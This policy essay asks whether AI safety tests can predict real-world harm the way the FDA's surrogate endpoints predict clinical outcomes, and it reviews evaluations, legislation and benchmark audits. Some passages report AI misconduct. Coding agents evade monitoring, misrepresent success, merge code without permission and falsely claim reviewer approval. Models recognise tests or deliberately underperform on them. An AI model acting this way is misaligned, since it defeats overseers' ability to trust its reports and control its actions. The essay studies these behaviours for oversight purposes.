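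Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused failures before. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. The second alternative was to assume that nothing would change. The simulation was closer than this assumption for only 11 of 20 behaviors and was no better overall, but it was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors where the real change was large. It is therefore most useful when a new model differs greatly from the last, which is also when a regulator most needs a forecast.

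The method largely avoids the problem of models suspecting a test, because it uses real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. OpenAI now uses the simulation in its pre-release safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the results of each action, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of similar actions, an AI judge picked the imitation over the real session 49.5 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean the judge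 could not tell them apart.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this forecast on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. A regulator could use WildChat for a rough check on a developer's figures, but would need the developer's own records to make the more accurate forecast.

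### Behavior common enough to count

Some serious misconduct is frequent enough to measure after release. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2 percent of the sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about as many included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. At that frequency, a few hundred sessions from a new model would give a useful estimate.

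After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built tests from the failures. It reported that improving scores on these tests led to safer behavior in production, which is the outcome a surrogate has to predict. The finding is encouraging, but OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring during the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the scores alone would have predicted.

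For frequent behavior that graders can see, a test could eventually reach the top tier as a validated surrogate, because each release allows its forecasts to be compared with actual behavior within weeks. OpenAI's simulation arguably already meets the "reasonably likely" tier for large changes in disallowed content, but only for the conversations it covers, which exclude business accounts, outside software built on the models and chats with attached files. Its record of four releases from one company is also much less evidence than supports bone density as a surrogate. The outcome it predicts is a bad reply, so even a perfect forecast of how often a chatbot encourages emotional dependence would not show how many users were harmed.

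The claim is weaker for behavior that a model hides. The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so misconduct it can't detect would appear as zero in both, and the forecast would look accurate. The grader looks for signs of deception in the model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this is why outside evaluators need access to models' internal states. A test for a behavior should remain a candidate surrogate until investigators can independently detect that behavior in real use.

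This method does not work for catastrophic harms. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Oversampling risky conversations could improve those odds, but not if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations would not trigger. Checking after release would not help either, because the first confirmed case would be the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent.

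If the middle tier requires a feasible confirmatory trial, as in the FDA's draft guidance, a test that predicts the absence of catastrophe can't rise above the candidate tier, however many prompts it contains. Developers could still add safeguards in response to a bad result. They could also validate the test against a more common behavior that might precede a catastrophe, such as the monitor evasion that Zhang counted, though they would still have to judge how that behavior relates to catastrophe.

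## How AI evaluations are graded and used by regulators now

When the FDA qualifies a measure, it names the measure, the patients it applies to and the decision it can support. AI laws and bills usually name the decision and leave the choice of test to the developer, an auditor or a future regulator. Researchers have proposed several ways to grade AI tests, but most grade a test's design, execution or reporting, and few cover whether its scores predict anything.

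### Decisions that depend on an evaluation

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this group. Providers must evaluate these models with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must attack them to find failures.

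The act names no test. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) criticize regulatory texts, citing the 2021 proposal for the act, for using words such as "robust", "reliable" and "standardized" without explaining what they mean in practice. A voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. Under the code, evaluations should be reproducible, internally valid and externally valid. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test environment, which is close to clinical validation. But each provider justifies its own tests, and the code has no procedure for making a test that one provider has justified acceptable for others.

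State laws in the US rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, and to summarize their assessments when they release a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the focus on transparency partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would also have barred releases that pose certain risks. The think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks (*Toward a Federal Framework*). Under such a law, an official can check whether a company followed its own framework, but the company chose the tests and nobody has to show that those tests predict harm.

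Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and each would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test | Main decision | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Whether a company may deploy a model, even internally | Safety standards that the government would set |
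| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Whether to approve a model for release | Set through a licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Whether to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would require a particular test. The SAFE AI Act is the least settled. Its sponsors released an outline in November 2026 and were still asking experts for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

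The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would place unusual demands on evaluations, because CAISI would need a scale on which a gain of a given size means the same thing for each new model. Current benchmarks are poor at this. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, contained so many broken tasks that OpenAI stopped recommending it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is enough time for about three of the twice-yearly laboratory trials that METR's essay proposes, so some validation could happen before the rules applied.

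### What the FRONTIER bill would ask a test to show

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, defines its aims in more detail. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has trial results for both.

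The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model must also provide "assistance not otherwise publicly available". An uplift trial can test for this because its control group works with ordinary sources, whereas a benchmark score measures only the model's performance. Active Site's laboratory trial made roughly the comparison the definition requires. If other companies' models count as publicly available, the control group should have those too, and the measured uplift would probably be smaller.

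The July bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the evidence came from an unqualified test, the developer could dispute both the result and the test itself, and experts could spend most of a 45-day order arguing about whether the benchmark is valid. If a public body had already qualified the test for this purpose, the hearing could focus on the model.

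The bill would license the organizations that test AI models rather than prescribe the tests. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises it because it doesn't "freeze a single testing method into statute". Verification organizations would compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of one whose work failed in practice. This is an advantage over having Congress write a list of benchmarks into law, since the list would soon be out of date. But revocation depends on someone noticing that a verifier was wrong. If a verifier approves ten models and no catastrophe follows, its methods may be excellent or the dangerous event may be rare. A careless verifier could therefore keep its license for years, and developers, who choose and pay the verifier, might prefer such a verifier.

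FRONTIER and several other rules already rely on an ungraded substitute measure, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU uses it to presume that a model poses systemic risk. The July FRONTIER bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and so does a 2025 Senate bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials can check the number without running the model, but it doesn't show what the model can do, and a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The July FRONTIER bill would let the regulator raise the threshold, but that would not help if dangerous models came to need fewer operations to train.

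The Senate bill comes closest to requiring prediction. Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to run standardized evaluations of how likely "adverse AI incidents" are, including loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure. A disclosure rule like the one in section 507 could work here, but some of the evaluations would be classified, and outsiders would have to trust those without seeing the evidence for them.

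Whoever validates a test will also need a record of what went wrong in use. Most of these laws and bills would start one by requiring developers to report serious incidents, but they define those incidents differently. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, found that a June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, counted some events as critical safety incidents even without actual harm, which the state laws require. The draft left out models that use deception to evade their developers' controls, which the state laws include. If each law counts different events, researchers will struggle to combine the reports into one outcome that a test could predict. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law, with a director who oversees evaluations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

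### The White House's voluntary approach

The Trump administration has relied on agreements with companies. An executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The administration finalized a voluntary framework for the tests in August. It had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the framework is published, developers can't learn from it which evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good.

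In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines for the commitments they had made in a September accord. Each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, and minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because each company sets its own standards, a pass at one may not mean the same as a pass at another.

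### What existing schemes grade

Checklists grade a benchmark's design. *BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel and colleagues, assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most didn't report statistical significance and were hard to replicate. *BenchRisk* (2025), by McGregor and colleagues, assesses how easily someone who relies on a benchmark could draw a wrong conclusion from it. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and gives credit for measures that prevent them. Both would help a regulator discard bad tests early, but a benchmark could do well on either without anyone having compared its scores with events outside the test.

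Evaluation cards are standard forms on which a developer reports which test it ran, the settings it used and the result. The cards do not themselves grade anything. They would make it easier to collect results from many models, which any study of trial-level surrogacy needs, but such a study also needs someone to record the outcomes.

Charnock and colleagues (2026) grade the access that outside evaluators get. At AL1, an evaluator can prompt the model but receives little information about it. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access and comprehensive information. Access matters most when testing for behavior that a model may hide, because an evaluator at AL1 can't check whether the model recognized the test. The levels describe only the conditions of a test, and an evaluator with full access could still run one whose score predicts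 nothing.

In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It advises evaluators to define what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, to report statistical uncertainty, and to limit their claims to what the results support. Defining the question first resembles writing a context of use, but evaluators write it for themselves, and no agency decides whether the evidence is good enough for that use.

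These schemes would work as parts of analytical validation. A regulator that combined them could require a sound design, a full report and enough access before accepting any result. It would still lack evidence on whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome, which is the question that separates the FDA's tiers.

### Two audits of safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only for risks their designers already knew about, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks. Five apply known weaknesses of machine learning to safety, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data, and two look for risks nobody has anticipated.

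Only 72 of the benchmarks, a third of the total, come with a clear account of their limits, so a regulator using any of the others isn't told what its scores can't be used for.

Yu and colleagues also object that 166 benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Yes-or-no counts can work well, as they do in fracture trials, where each event counted is a known harm. But a failed prompt may be anything from a rude joke to instructions for a weapon, so the rate alone doesn't show how serious the failures are. Just 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

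Yu and colleagues connect a score with real use by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and WildChat, a collection of public chats. The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to their inputs.

| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected harmful replies per million queries |
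|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the expected numbers of harmful replies differ by a factor of about 800. The paper gives 11,500 per million for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These figures result from multiplying each category's failure rate by the other's share of queries. If the listed inputs are right, sexual content produces more harmful replies than violence. Such mistakes are easy to make, which is a good reason for a public body to require the data and calculations behind a score.

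The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. Benchmark prompts looked little like real queries in Kaur's comparison, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Before a regulator could rely on the formula's forecast, someone would have to compare it with real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with their own forecast. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm.

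The second audit covers a widely used score from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five sets of tests into a single number for each model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four sets that plausibly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Average pass rates on three of them were between 92 and 94 percent, so these sets can barely distinguish the models. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average of 67 percent, still varied enough to study.

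Stewart and colleagues then tested whether HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse or several. If it measures one, an AI model's overall tendency to refuse and the difficulty of each prompt should be enough to predict which prompts the model passes. They took the results of 81 AI models on 398 prompts, hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The best statistical model with a single tendency had an average error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, had an error of 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72 to 77 percent.

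That improvement is moderate but has practical consequences. A quarter of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that complied with all 56 and refused everything else would score 86 percent, well above the average. A regulator who used the total score to decide whether to release the model would see a good result and miss the most important failure.

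The audit also compared models from different developers that had the same overall tendency to refuse. These models passed some prompts at different rates. Most of the differences disappeared once Stewart and colleagues matched the models on their tendency to refuse the relevant kind of request, which suggests that averaging across kinds of request had caused them. The audit included only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, so it could not rule out real differences between the companies.

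A score that combines several tendencies can still be a good surrogate if the combination predicts harm and suits the decision. A regulator making a decision about biological weapons would start with the prompts on that subject, then look for evidence that they predict misuse. Stewart and colleagues studied only whether the score has a clear meaning, so their audit can't provide that evidence.

### For and against borrowing from the FDA

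Some researchers think the missing evidence calls for new institutions. Drawing on the history of safety testing for drugs, aircraft and cars, Weidinger and colleagues argue in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) that AI metrics should track performance in real use, that researchers should keep refining them, and that this work needs lasting institutions and shared norms. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that companies produce evidence about drugs because the FDA can keep their products off the market, and that this demand for evidence helped build a field of expertise.

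Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that any institution could make benchmark scores fit for regulation while AI models remain so poorly understood. They wrote 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, in 20 ways each, changing only the formatting (for example, from lower to upper case) or the wording of the instructions. They tested 11 open models and had another model grade the 35,200 answers. For most models, scores on the best and worst versions differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for Mixtral 8x7B the gap reached 20. When asked for ways to commit suicide or smuggle drugs, some models refused in one format and answered in another.

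Part of that gap may be chance. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the best and worst of 20 pass rates on 160 prompts could differ by several points even if the format had no effect. But about a quarter of the pairs of versions the researchers compared differed significantly, so format matters too. Testers could average over many formats, just as a doctor takes several blood pressure readings. They could also report the result for the worst format, which is more relevant when an attacker can try them all. The models, with at most 70 billion parameters, were also far smaller than those regulators worry about most.

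Averaging doesn't answer the deeper argument, which is that there is no theory for generalizing from benchmark results. Stanovsky and colleagues compare benchmarks with crash tests. An engineer who knows that a car protects its passengers at 100 kilometers per hour can infer from known physics that it will protect them at lower speeds. But nobody knows which features of a prompt or a situation determine how a model behaves, so a good score on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

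The FDA's rules support part of this argument. A validated surrogate needs a clear mechanism as well as a strong record of trials, and fluoride showed how far statistics alone can mislead. Interpretability research would be the nearest equivalent to studying the mechanism in AI models, and Stanovsky and colleagues think regulation through benchmarks would need major breakthroughs in it.

Weidinger and AI Now's side has a good answer for common outcomes. When people can observe an outcome every week, regulators can check a prediction repeatedly without a complete theory of why it works. OpenAI's simulation did this for unwanted replies, with some success. So Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they state generally that safety scores do not indicate performance after deployment. Their argument is much stronger for rare harms, where nobody can keep checking predictions and regulators would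 have to rely more on a theory.

One proposal is to regulate uses of AI instead of models. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, a human expert would have to stay involved, and audits would examine what the system did in practice. Lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text, would need only warnings and other information for users. Regulators could apply these rules without keeping up with each new model.

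The proposal works less well for misuse of a general-purpose model. No doctor or judge supervises someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, and the company must decide whether to release the model before it knows who will use it. Human oversight also needs its own evidence. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that the expert could become a rubber stamp, and the same worry arises when a pathologist reviews AIM-NASH's scores.

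The two sides are closer than they appear, because audits of real outputs would produce much of the record an institution needs to validate a test. A hospital that audits an AI diagnosis tool learns how often it was wrong, and researchers could compare those errors with the tool's earlier scores. Creating an institution would not guarantee that anyone makes the comparison. The FDA has the authority and expertise that AI Now admires, yet Wallach and colleagues found no published meta-analysis for most of the surrogates they checked.

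## What a public qualification scheme for AI evaluations would contain

A public scheme for AI evaluations would need an entry for each test, stating which decisions its scores can support, what evidence justifies that use, and how long the approval lasts. No agency has proposed the scheme below. Many of its parts come from FDA practice, but its entries, thresholds and dates are illustrations.

### How much evidence a decision needs

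The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for drug companies that use AI models to produce evidence about a drug. These companies use the model as a measuring instrument, whereas an AI evaluation tests the model itself, but the FDA's way of setting the standard of evidence works in both cases.

A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use. It then rates the risk of relying on the model by combining two factors. Influence is how much the answer depends on the model rather than on other evidence. Consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. As the combined risk rises, the company must meet a stricter performance standard and document more.

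The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to pick the trial participants who can go home after a dose instead of being observed for 24 hours. Nothing else informs the choice, so the model's influence is high, and the consequence of a wrong choice is also high. In the second, an AI system checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of a drug. The consequence of a wrong volume is high too, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

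By the same reasoning, a regulator could accept fairly modest evidence for a biology benchmark used to choose models for a laboratory trial. It would need far more evidence to let a company release a model without safeguards because of the score alone.

If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, or add controls that limit the damage from an error. It can also change its approach or narrow the context of use. A regulator could treat a weak AI evaluation similarly, keeping the test but not basing a decision on it alone.

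### One context of use in full

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, uses "evaluation" for the complete process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions and the grading. A context of use should cover all of this, because a change to any part can change the score. An entry for a biology knowledge test might look like this:

| Element | Illustrative wording |
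|---|---|
| Test | Version 3 of a bank of 400 unpublished questions on planning and troubleshooting virology experiments, with its grading rules |
| System type | General-purpose language models, whether hosted by the developer or released for download |
| Version range | The exact model tested, with the tools it will have on release; further training or new tools require a new test |
| Elicitation | Independent testers switch off safety filters and take the best score from five standard setups; for downloadable models, they also try further training |
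| Score threshold | The upper end of the score's 95 percent confidence interval reaches the median score of virology experts |
| Permitted decision | Requiring approved safeguards before release, or a laboratory uplift trial |
| Excluded decisions | Releasing a model without safeguards, removing existing safeguards, or estimating how much the model helps novices |
| Expiry | 12 months after listing, or earlier if questions leak or almost every new model reaches the threshold |

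The threshold uses the upper end of the interval so that an imprecise result leads to more caution. Suppose the median expert answers 50 percent of the questions correctly and a model answers 46 percent. With 400 questions, the interval would be about 41 to 51 percent, so the regulator could require safeguards. With 1,600 questions, it would be about 44 to 48 percent, so the regulator could not require them. A developer that believes its model is harmless therefore has a reason to accept a longer test.

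Leading models already beat experts on most tests of this kind, so this entry could not distinguish one leading model from another. It would mainly help a regulator sort smaller models.

Developers already write parts of such a statement for themselves. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would matter and how test results connect to release decisions. With a public entry, every developer would have to use the same wording.

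### Adding safeguards and removing them

Under this entry, a regulator can add safeguards after a high score but cannot remove them after a low one. An invented example shows how a test can be good enough to justify adding safeguards but not removing them.

Suppose 20 of 100 models would substantially help a novice build a weapon. The test flags 16 of them, along with 24 of the 80 harmless models. Suppose also that the filters work, and that the regulator considers a dangerous model without filters 100 times as bad as a harmless model with them.

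| Rule | Dangerous models without filters | Harmless models with filters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Filters on flagged models only | 4 | 24 | 424 |
| Filters on every model | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The cost is 424 when only the flagged models have filters, compared with 2,000 when no model has them and 80 when every model does.

With the same rate of false alarms, the test would justify removing filters only if it caught more than 97 percent of dangerous models. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to run it on more than 100 dangerous models without missing any. They could build such models as positive controls, but a hundred variants of a few models would not count as a hundred independent cases.

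Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score is reassuring only if testers have thought of every route to harm, chosen a task that a model must master before it can do the dangerous one, and drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes that testers never considered.

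They would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would not let developers cite the results as evidence of safety. They would also halt development when the justification is inadequate. Since they think nobody can yet justify many of the assumptions, that rule could stop much of the field. A milder response to unjustified assumptions is to keep safeguards in place after a low score.

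Adding safeguards without ever removing them would also be a mistake, because filters also block legitimate scientists. A developer could seek to have safeguards removed by running an uplift trial, but the trial would have to be large enough to rule out an effect that mattered, and Active Site's trial was too small to do so.

### Five illustrative entries

The tier in each entry describes how well the score stands in for the outcome. The entry can permit a narrower use that is still worthwhile, just as the FDA accepts kidney volume for selecting patients.

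| Test | Illustrative tier and reason | Permitted use | Missing study | Event that ends the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product evaluation for one company's support agent | Reasonably likely, for large changes: versions with much better scores also satisfied more customers | Provisional release of a large improvement, followed by an A/B test | A/B tests of many smaller changes, corrected for noise | Random audits show more failed releases than the agreed limit |
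| Coding benchmark | Candidate: too few models to show whether useful code increases with the score | Rough screening of models | Maintainers' reviews of work by a dozen or more models | An audit finds faults in more than 5 percent of tasks |
| Biology knowledge test | Candidate: one inconclusive laboratory trial | Requiring safeguards or an uplift trial | The same laboratory tasks with models that have different scores | Questions leak, or almost every new model reaches the threshold |
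| Harmful-request benchmark | Candidate: fixed prompts differ from real requests | Requiring fixes after a bad result in one category of harm | Forecasts for each category, checked against real conversations after several releases | A model known to be dangerous passes |
| Test of agent conduct | Candidate: models may recognize the test | Restricting an agent that misbehaves | Comparison with misconduct that independent investigators find in real use | Investigators find serious misconduct in an agent that passed |

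None of the five is a validated surrogate. The first also covers only one company's product, so other developers could reuse its procedure but not its result.

The events in the last column would automatically suspend a listing, and the agency would have to publish its reasons for restoring it. The FDA's table has no such mechanism, and its row for preterm birth stayed in place after the drug left the market.

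### A shared limit on AI progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a use that would need a far more trusted measure than any of these. Under the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and often report its logarithm, called the loss. Developers would agree on a perplexity limit and would not train a model below it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

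Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes them:

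- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks.
- Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test.
- A limit on loss could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures in the oaoage report illustrate the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 compared with 149). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

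Loss also fails a basic requirement of analytical validation, because developers' figures aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70 per token, and another divides it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. The second model has the lower loss per token but is worse at predicting the passage, because its total loss is 960 and the first model's is 910. A public body could fix this by testing every model on the same unpublished text and reporting the loss per character.

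Even then, loss would be only a candidate surrogate for dangerous capability. A regulator could reasonably require a review when a model's loss falls below a set level, but it could not reasonably treat a loss above that level as permission to continue, since o1 shows how much capability a model can gain with no change in loss. Loss has an advantage over the training-operation counts used in several laws and bills, because it also falls when developers train more efficiently.

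Kaplan favors combining measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Using several measures makes a dangerous model less likely to go undetected, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, and the errors are independent, then 27 percent of harmless models will trigger a review. That rate may be acceptable for reviews, but a flag would be a poor basis for stopping a company's work.

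### Models that change faster than the evidence

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss falls as much in seven or eight weeks as it previously did in a year. Loss is an incomplete measure, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

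A fixed expiry date is therefore not enough, and an entry could also lapse for any model more capable than those in its supporting studies. If researchers had compared a biology test with laboratory results for models scoring between 30 and 70 percent on the test, a model scoring 90 percent would fall outside the evidence. The regulator could still add safeguards because of that score, but could not use the entry to estimate uplift or for anything else that depended on the measured relation between test scores and laboratory results.

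Under the FDA's draft guidance, a drug manufacturer that relies on an AI model writes down how often it will check the model's performance and what would trigger a new test. It can also agree with the agency in advance on which changes need no new submission. The owner of an AI evaluation could plan for new questions in the same way. It would run the old and new versions on the same ten or twenty models, and if the scores matched closely enough, the evidence for the old version would also apply to the new one. A change in what the evaluation measures would require a new application.

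This would spare the evaluation's owner a full review for every update, which matters because the FDA's program takes years, but it would not make laboratory trials faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The hands-on part of Active Site's trial took eight weeks, so it could just fit within the longer wait, but recruitment and analysis would not fit as well. Fourteen days would leave time only for tests that the regulator had already qualified.

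### Questions that leak into training

Under the FDA's draft, test data should be independent of the data used to develop a model. A company has to explain how it kept the two apart and justify any overlap. Drug companies can keep them apart by testing on patients from another trial or hospital. A public benchmark can't guarantee this separation, because anyone can copy its questions onto a website that later ends up in training data.

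OpenAI measured model loss on a fixed set of its own unpublished code, which reduces the risk of leaks. But outsiders can't inspect the code, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the set is small.

A public body could keep most of its questions sealed and publish a matched sample so that outsiders could judge their quality. Comparing scores on the two sets would also help detect leaks. If a model answered 78 percent of 200 published questions correctly but only 64 percent of 200 sealed ones, the 14-point gap would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The body would use only the sealed score. It could publish old questions as it replaced them, except those that contained dangerous information. Section 507 is a precedent for withholding such material while publicly acknowledging that it exists.

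Sealed questions can still leak during the test, because a hosted model receives them on the developer's servers. Evaluators would need to run the model on computers they control, or work inside the company and confirm that it keeps no copy of the questions.

### Developers who optimize for the listed tests

Listing an evaluation gives developers a reason to change its score without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. A developer wants a high score on a test of good conduct, but a low score on a test where a high score triggers safeguards. It could get the low score by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, or by training the model to fail the listed questions while keeping it useful for related tasks.

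Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in defining which uses of computing power a law should restrict. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies can't avoid by relabeling their activities. They would also rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The same standards suit a test that triggers safeguards, since a developer that disputes the result can pay for a better study.

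The qualifying body should also keep a second, unlisted test of the same ability and run it on a random sample of models. If scores improve on the listed test but not on the unlisted one, developers have probably trained for the listed test, and the body should suspend its entry. A positive control would catch weak elicitation. Neither check would work well against a model that recognizes both tests and deliberately holds back, which is one reason the conduct test in the table can't support removing safeguards.

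### Results from competing companies

A study of trial-level surrogacy needs results from many models, which belong to competing companies. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Even a company that cooperates with evaluators may withhold a lot from publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

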